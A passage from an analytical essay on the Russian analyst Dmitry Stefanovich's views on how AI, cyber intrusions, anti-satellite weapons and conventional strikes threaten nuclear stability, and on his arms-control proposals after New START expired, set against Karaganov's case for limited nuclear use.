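Stefanovich does not explain why poor communication should favour the destabilising effects. One likely reason is that governments can test their own AI but have to guess at an adversary's. Inspectors can count missiles and look at a glider, but he told Subbotin that control over software is "simply impossible". If a government cannot find out whether a rival's software can track its mobile missiles, it may assume the software can, and build more missiles or prepare to fire them sooner. Stefanovich thinks the nuclear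 powers could still exchange information about their concerns.

### Spying, sabotage and attacks before launch

Stefanovich explained in his 2017 article that an intruder can use the same way into a network to plant a program that copies information or one that disables a command network. A defender who discovers the intrusion therefore cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. Even if the defender correctly concludes that the intruder is spying, the intruder could replace the spying program with a destructive one when relations get worse.

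A company that finds an intruder in its network might watch them for a while, but a state that finds one in the network carrying its launch orders may fear that waiting will leave it unable to retaliate. Stefanovich thinks the state might strike back, and not only in cyberspace. It may also struggle to work out who is responsible, because governments can act through hired hackers. He adds that even an attempt to interfere with a training simulator could look like an attack on nuclear forces.

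Some threats of sabotage are deliberate. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it takes off, for example by hacking its control system. Stefanovich, who borrows the point from the British think tank Chatham House, describes two countries, A and B. If A believes B can disable its missiles, A has a reason to use them early in a conflict, while they still work. If B is bluffing, A may call the bluff. If B overestimates its ability, it may act too boldly and start a war. B cannot easily prove its ability, because revealing the weakness it would exploit would allow A to repair it.

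Fear of hacking has also led nuclear powers to protect their command networks better. Stefanovich argues that the old-fashioned data storage in both countries' nuclear forces, which people mock, is one of the more effective protections.

### Could several warning sensors fail together?

Stefanovich offers the reassurance that the many parts of a warning system are very unlikely to raise the same false alarm. That depends on their faults being independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a shared fault, perhaps in software that merges their data, also makes both falsely show an attack one day in 10,000, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once every 27 years.

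Engineers reduce this risk by using sensors that work on different physical principles, so a natural event that fools the satellites should not fool the radars. But a hacker would look for whatever the two have in common. One failure can also spread. In a 2010 incident that Stefanovich cites, 50 American intercontinental missiles at a base in Wyoming went offline at the same time. He compares the incident to a cyberattack but does not say it was one.

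Fetter and colleagues say outsiders also do not know whether Russia requires its radars to confirm a satellite warning. The United States requires this, but they suggest that large numbers of gliders might lead it to drop the rule and rely on two kinds of infrared satellite data instead. That would give the president more time but make the two warnings less independent. Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launching on warning the riskiest choice, since a small error could cause a catastrophe.

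Stefanovich's argument is therefore convincing for random faults and much less so for an attack that someone has designed to deceive the whole system.

### Satellites

Satellites provide warning, communications and targeting data, so an attack on them can affect a nuclear force without damaging any warheads. Stefanovich distinguishes destructive attacks, such as hitting a satellite with an interceptor, from those that temporarily disable its sensors or radio links. He considers strikes on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space, the greatest threat. Hacking a ground station may be easier than reaching a satellite in orbit, and he notes that non-state groups can obtain the necessary malware.

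In the 2024 chapter, he describes how competition in space could spread to nuclear forces. When one country has superior satellites, another has more reason to build anti-satellite weapons. The first responds by launching replacements quickly and deploying large constellations of small satellites, which are harder to disable. But these constellations can also be used to watch the ground more closely, so the second country begins to doubt that its missiles can stay hidden and may adopt a doctrine of using them earlier.

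Stefanovich hopes the great powers might agree not to attack certain space systems, because these powers depend on such systems most. He makes an exception for direct conflict between them, in which he says space would be far from the main concern. This seems wrong for early-warning satellites. A country that lost them during a conventional war would have to decide whether its enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike.

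His account of who is causing the problem is also incomplete. His 2025 article names only the United States as seeking anti-satellite weapons, but Bendett and colleagues reported in 2021 that Russia was developing systems to disrupt satellites and potentially attack them in orbit. Warren considers such weapons a greater threat to American nuclear command than Russia's hypersonic missiles.

### Conventional attacks on strategic targets

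Strategic non-nuclear weapons are conventional, cyber or other weapons that can perform tasks once reserved for nuclear ones. Stefanovich groups their targets into three classes:

- nuclear forces themselves, with their command systems, early-warning radars and satellites, and strategic missile defences;
- the forces that protect them, such as warships and the air defences around missile and bomber bases;
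- infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, including ports, bridges, factories and power plants.

In the 2024 chapter, he describes a scenario he calls "a real Boogeyman for Russian military thought". An enemy destroys many Russian nuclear weapons and command posts with conventional missiles, uses nuclear weapons on any targets those missiles cannot destroy, and then shoots down the few missiles Russia fires back. In the worked example's terms, the attack reduces survival and the defences reduce penetration.

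He did not think conventional weapons could do all this yet. They mainly threatened soft targets, and Russia's long-range strikes on Ukraine had not produced truly strategic effects. He concluded that if Russian planners are disappointed by conventional weapons, they may rely more heavily on nuclear ones.

By autumn 2025 Stefanovich had more cases to cite. Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian heavy bombers, their bases and early-warning radars. Russia had struck Ukraine's arms industry, energy system and missile factories. Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and American bombers had hit Iranian nuclear sites with conventional bombs. Iran had fired conventional missiles at headquarters, refineries and airbases in Israel, and had hit American communications equipment in Qatar.

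Stefanovich concludes that conventional weapons can reach strategic targets but usually disrupt rather than destroy them. He also finds that aircraft able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons are useful but can become a liability. Russia has used heavy bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack part of Russia's nuclear force. No nuclear war followed, and Stefanovich writes that there is "no automation in escalation" and that the use of force has so far remained fairly measured.

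Later evidence points the same way. Russia fired an Oreshnik missile at Lviv in January 2026, the weapon's second use in the war, and no wider conflict followed. In the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, George Perkovich reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts say neither country made a nuclear threat or perceived one from the other in their recent conflict, although Trump said he had stopped a nuclear war. An Atlantic Council (2021) brief had already disputed the theory that mixing nuclear and conventional forces creates a significant risk of accidental escalation, calling its reasoning logically inconsistent.

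But these cases are a limited test. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so neither could have answered an ambiguous missile with a nuclear launch. A Carnegie Endowment study of warhead ambiguity argues that only the United States and Russia can begin a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode. Confusion about a missile in flight is therefore most dangerous in a war between those two, which has never happened. Escalation in Ukraine was not automatic, but restraint there may have been less secure than it looked. American officials say that Russia seriously considered using a nuclear weapon to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to Warren.

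## Reducing risk between Russia and the West

Stefanovich does not expect Russia and the United States to become friendly soon, so most of his proposals are meant for rivals that will keep arming against each other. The smallest proposals require no treaty and very little trust.

### Shared definitions and expert talks

The P5 states have worked on a glossary of key nuclear terms. In his 2019 review of the American cyber report, Stefanovich suggested adding a section on cyber threats to the glossary. In the 2025 article, he proposed a similar glossary for AI, hypersonic technologies and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, to help Track II dialogue while governments are not talking.

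A glossary is meant to prevent misunderstandings. Stefanovich counts Kinzhal as hypersonic and some Western specialists do not, so Moscow and Washington could disagree about whether a limit on hypersonic weapons covers it. Even "strategic stability" has more than one definition. *Стабильная стратегичность* compares the narrow one, the absence of reasons for a nuclear first strike, with one from a 2023 American report, under which rivals see neither an urgent need nor a real chance to use force at each other's expense. A diplomat who promises to strengthen strategic stability could therefore mean preventing only a nuclear first strike, or any use of force between rivals.

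The UN's disarmament research institute published a lexicon for space security in 2023, which Stefanovich cites as a success. He admits that a glossary could itself become a problem, presumably because states would argue over the wording. But he thinks that even if talks about terms fail, each side learns how the other reasons.

Track II dialogue has continued through the war. On 3 February 2026, two days before New START expired, the Stimson Center and the Oppenheimer Project held an online discussion between American and Russian specialists, recorded in The Trialogue's *The Expiration of New Start*. Stefanovich was one of three Russian speakers. Such meetings are useful only if officials take notice, and there is little evidence that they do. Stefanovich's best example of official attention is that Russian Defence Ministry representatives attended the Moscow presentation of the American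 cyber report.

### Cyber protection, and why states will keep hacking

Stefanovich wants each state to protect its nuclear networks from intruders by training personnel better and checking foreign-made components for hidden implants. The P5 could then compile the methods that work into handbooks to distribute at an NPT review conference. A government can publish advice on training without revealing how its own network is laid out.

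The 2026 conference was an obvious occasion for this. In February, Stefanovich told Subbotin that it would "surely" force the P5 to offer some constructive ideas. By June, he told Nosenko that such expectations "would look strange", because the three Western nuclear powers were so far apart from Russia and China. The conference ended without an agreed final document, and his main comfort was that no state had announced it was leaving the treaty.

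He is more doubtful about an agreement not to hack. All nuclear powers want to rule out accidental interference with nuclear weapons, but their intelligence services break into adversaries' systems on purpose. States could try to ban sabotage and allow spying, but victims cannot reliably tell the two apart. A ban on every intrusion would be clearer, but governments would have to stop spying on the forces they most want to know about. Stefanovich concludes that new rules of behaviour in cyberspace are unlikely to be fully implemented.

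Stefanovich suggests classifying cyber weapons by the harm they do and holding joint exercises, ideally with likely adversaries, to practise using emergency communication channels. Officials who discovered an intrusion during a crisis would then know whom to contact, though the exercises would not prevent the intrusion itself.

### Unilateral statements and rules for autonomous weapons

Where states cannot agree on rules, Stefanovich proposes that each announce what it considers acceptable and what would always lead to rapid escalation. An adversary would then be less likely to cross a line unknowingly. His examples are the pledge by Russia and other states not to be the first to place weapons in space, and the American initiative on responsible military use of AI. He considers such statements far from ideal but good enough as first steps. Their main weakness is that governments can withdraw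 them at any time. Russia is the only P5 state that has not made a statement on human control of nuclear decisions.

Stefanovich proposes transparency about the chain from operator to weapon, covering anti-ship missiles, air defences and the procedures for using decision-support systems in early warning. This addresses the fear that a rival's machines act alone. A government might disclose, for instance, how many officers must confirm a target and which sensors they consult, without handing over any software. However, outsiders could not verify this description, and knowing where a human confirms the data would help an enemy choose whom to deceive.

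Stefanovich suggested bilateral agreements to prevent incidents between autonomous systems. An obvious model is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other and to signal their intentions. An underwater drone has no captain to interpret signals, so its software would need to contain the rule, perhaps as an instruction to withdraw when it meets an unknown vehicle. Neither navy could inspect the other's code, but each could watch how the other's drones behaved over many encounters, so such an agreement would be easier to monitor than most limits on AI. Russia and the United States have not negotiated one for drones.

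### Submarines and satellites

In *The view from Moscow*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stefanovich (2026) recommends "behavioral arms control", which limits what forces do rather than what they own. He would start with ballistic missile submarines, because they are the only part of the P5's nuclear arsenals that is at all symmetrical. The five states would write down their existing patrol practices and notify each other of missile launches from submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on launch notifications in 1988, so the main change would be to include China, France and the United Kingdom in a common system.

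Notifications reduce the risk that somebody mistakes a test for an attack. Stefanovich also sees a benefit in agreeing on a normal number of submarines at sea, because sending out more would then be a clear signal. Other states would know that something had changed but not necessarily why, since a state that sends its submarines to sea to protect them looks much like one that is preparing to fire.

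Stefanovich wants restraint over attacks on space systems, which would protect the satellites that nuclear forces depend on. India and Pakistan provide a precedent on the ground, as they still have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The record in space is poor. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2021, which its pledge about placing weapons in orbit did not forbid. The United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of such missiles. Stefanovich recommends unilateral statements of this sort but does not include this one among his examples. In May 2026 he acknowledged that Russia's anti-satellite capabilities are developing rapidly, and presented them as part of its answer to American threats.

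### The security equation

The "security equation" is Russia's proposal to negotiate over all offensive and defensive arms, nuclear and non-nuclear, that can perform strategic tasks. Stefanovich considers it a good foundation for negotiations. He and Buzhinskiy had set out a similarly wide agenda in a 2021 paper for the *Security Index Occasional Paper Series* (№ 3 (18)), which covered short-range nuclear weapons, conventional precision missiles, missile defence and space.

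If a treaty limited only nuclear warheads, states could still build conventional missiles that destroy more of a rival's arsenal, and defences that stop more of the weapons that survive. In *The view from Moscow*, Stefanovich returns to his "Boogeyman" scenario and adds that Russians now expect satellites and AI-assisted planning to link American and allied forces into a single system.

This diagnosis is coherent but very hard to turn into a treaty. An equation needs common units, and nobody has agreed how many missile interceptors equal one nuclear-armed submarine. A conventional cruise missile that can hit a command post can also hit a bridge, so counting it as strategic would bring much of an ordinary navy or air force into the talks. In October 2025 Putin described a scope that included attack submarines, tactical nuclear weapons and the arsenals of all nuclear states, according to the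 PIR Center chapter. Either side could easily find a reason not to sign a treaty that broad.

In the Arms Control Association's *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*, Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives another reason for doubt. He argues that the Kremlin cares most about having its interests acknowledged, and that numerical parity has rarely decided its choices. Russia accepted significant disparities in treaties of 1993 and 2002. If he is right, the security equation is partly a demand for recognition, which no formula for comparing weapons would satisfy.

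Stefanovich has answered some of this. He concedes that no single document can cover every concern and would accept a mixture of treaties, political commitments and unilateral steps. Negotiators could begin with a narrow category, such as ground-launched hypersonic weapons, and widen it later. They could also simplify the counting, as New START did by treating each heavy bomber as one warhead.

He told Subbotin that a five-power version of New START was "something bordering on fantasy". The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year between two countries, and with five the inspectors "would end up living on planes". He also doubts that the United States would let China have 1,500 deployed strategic warheads, or that Russia would accept the same number for France and for Britain. He thinks China, France and Britain would in turn refuse to make their inferiority permanent. The argument is persuasive,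 and it counts against his own government's demand to include the British and French arsenals as much as against the American demand to include China's. It does not address how anyone would verify limits on conventional missiles or missile defence.

### The moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

Until 2019, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Planners worry about these missiles because they leave little time for a decision. After the treaty collapsed, Russia proposed a mutual moratorium on deploying them, but in August 2025 its Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer felt bound by its own restraint. Stefanovich describes the moratorium as "an easy win for everyone" that failed. In 2026 he added that it had somewhat slowed both countries' programmes.

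NATO governments did not see the freeze as an easy win because they had concluded that Russia had already deployed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, so a freeze would have left Russia with missiles and NATO with none. Russia denied the violation. In 2020 Putin offered to keep the missile out of European Russia and to allow mutual checks. This met part of the objection, but the launchers are mobile and could return. The United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in April 2024, and Russia fired Oreshnik at Ukraine that November, nine months before it formally ended the moratorium.

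The next attempt may be harder still. On his Telegram channel, *#STRATDELA*, Stefanovich quoted a claim from an American article of May 2026 that Russia would not seriously discuss shorter-range nuclear weapons until the United States deployed more of its own. He replied that Russia would hardly discuss them while any American ones were present in the regions concerned. If both are describing their governments correctly, each government expects the other to give way before talks begin.

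### New START and the year after

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe its main numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The aim was to prevent a sudden build-up by having each side stay within its existing limits. In the PIR Center chapter, Stefanovich calls this an "unconditional extension", but the chapter also quotes Putin describing the measure as feasible only if the United States does the same and avoids steps that would upset the balance of deterrence.

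The offer also covered only numerical limits, not inspections. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023. He tied Russia's return to an end to American military support for Ukraine and to the inclusion of British and French weapons, according to UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START*. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so Washington would have had to rely on its intelligence agencies to judge whether Russia was complying.

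Stefanovich discusses the end of New START in the 2025 chapter, the February 2026 interview and *The view from Moscow*, but mentions Russia's suspension of the treaty in none of them. *The view from Moscow* calls the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the most dramatic bad decision of recent decades, and mentions the war in Ukraine only as a reason why information about Russian industry is scarce. He comes closest to addressing the suspension when he acknowledges that both sides have grounds for accusations and that progress will need mutual concessions. Russian law may explain his caution about the war, but leaving out the suspension is still a serious gap. A reader who relied on him would learn that Russia offered restraint and the United States ignored it, but not that Russia had stopped the inspections that would have made the offer easier to accept.

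The American objection was mostly about China. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) favoured new negotiations with Russia but opposed observing the old limits in the meantime. According to a Quincy Institute brief, Trump said of the treaty in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement with more participants. Stefanovich answers that Washington wants an arsenal larger than both Russia's and China's, and that neither will accept this. If Washington means the two combined, the arithmetic supports him, because an American arsenal equal to their total would end Russia's parity with the United States unless China had no weapons.

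On the day the treaty expired, he told Subbotin that "catastrophe" was too strong a word. He did not expect a sudden jump in deployments, but thought a large expansion was possible within three to five years. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

Those talks made little progress. In June, Ryabkov said that Russia had noticed some American signals about discussing strategic stability but that no dialogue was taking place, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported (Kartashov, 2026). When the six months ran out in August, a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

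Both countries nevertheless seem to have held back. Stefanovich noted in his newsletter *STRATDELA #40* (2026) that the US Air Force was ready to return all its B-52H bombers to nuclear missions and to put multiple warheads on its available missiles, but that neither government had explicitly decided to expand. In May he wrote that neither seemed to be actively deploying warheads beyond the old limits. This fits his view that restraint can outlast a treaty, at least for a few months. It may also reflect bottlenecks that slow both arms industries, which he mentions.

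On 19 November, Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the state agency Sputnik. The P5 leaders had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 16 November, Stefanovich had predicted that Putin, Trump and Xi would reach no nuclear agreement and might at best compare concerns.

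### Deterrent signals and limited nuclear use

Stefanovich puts so much effort into communication because adversaries can misread each other's signals. A state that fears attack moves forces, holds an exercise or tests a missile to warn its adversary off. The adversary sees this as preparation for war and responds with warnings of its own, which the first state takes as proof that its fear was justified. This brings them closer to war even if both intend only to deter. He therefore wants any deterrent operation to include an effort to explain it, and "extra steps" to make sure the other side has understood.

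Some strategists think that a state whose warnings have failed could restore deterrence by using one or a few nuclear weapons. Stefanovich calls this "a terminal stage of the flawed logic". If an adversary has misread every earlier signal, there is little reason to expect it to interpret a nuclear explosion correctly, when it has far less time and its communications may be damaged. He also argues that nobody can fully manage escalation, and that governments deliberately keep others uncertain about what would make them use nuclear weapons.

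Sergei Karaganov takes the opposite position. In June 2023 he argued that Russia had set its threshold for nuclear use too high and that the West was no longer afraid. He wanted Russia to lower the threshold, climb the escalation ladder quickly and, if the West still did not retreat, strike targets in several European countries. He thought the United States would not risk its own cities to avenge them. He believed that restoring fear in this way could prevent a world war.

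Karaganov and Stefanovich both see arms control as a tool of national interest. In an article that MEMRI translated, Karaganov writes that states used it to curb spending and push opponents into unfavourable kinds of competition, and he finds it hard to say whether it did more good or harm. Stefanovich wants to "re-brand" arms control as part of a state's security arsenal, because he thinks governments will not support it for the good of humanity. But Stefanovich concludes that Russia would be safer with arms limits, while Karaganov relies on fear.

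Karaganov's views have some support in Russia. At a round table of MGIMO and the PIR Center, where Stefanovich is an adviser, one speaker called for more intimidation and for "escalation for the sake of de-escalation", according to a summary by the PIR Center. In November 2024 Russia also loosened its official conditions for nuclear use, though not nearly as far as Karaganov wanted. By contrast, Stefanovich's IMEMO colleague Konstantin Bogdanov warns in *Do Not Invite Disaster* (2025) that supporters of strategic deterrence underestimate the nuclear risks that new non-nuclear weapons create.

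Karaganov is right that fear can restrain governments, and Western leaders limited some of their help to Ukraine because they feared escalation. But his plan depends on an American president deciding to do nothing after a nuclear strike on an ally. If Karaganov has misjudged that decision, Russia could face the war he wants to prevent. Stefanovich's plan can fail too, since an adversary may ignore explanations and notifications, but Russia would still have its deterrent and time to try something else. Stefanovich's criticism of limited nuclear use also applies to American planners who want theatre weapons for a limited nuclear reply. He does not name these planners or Karaganov in the 2025 chapter.
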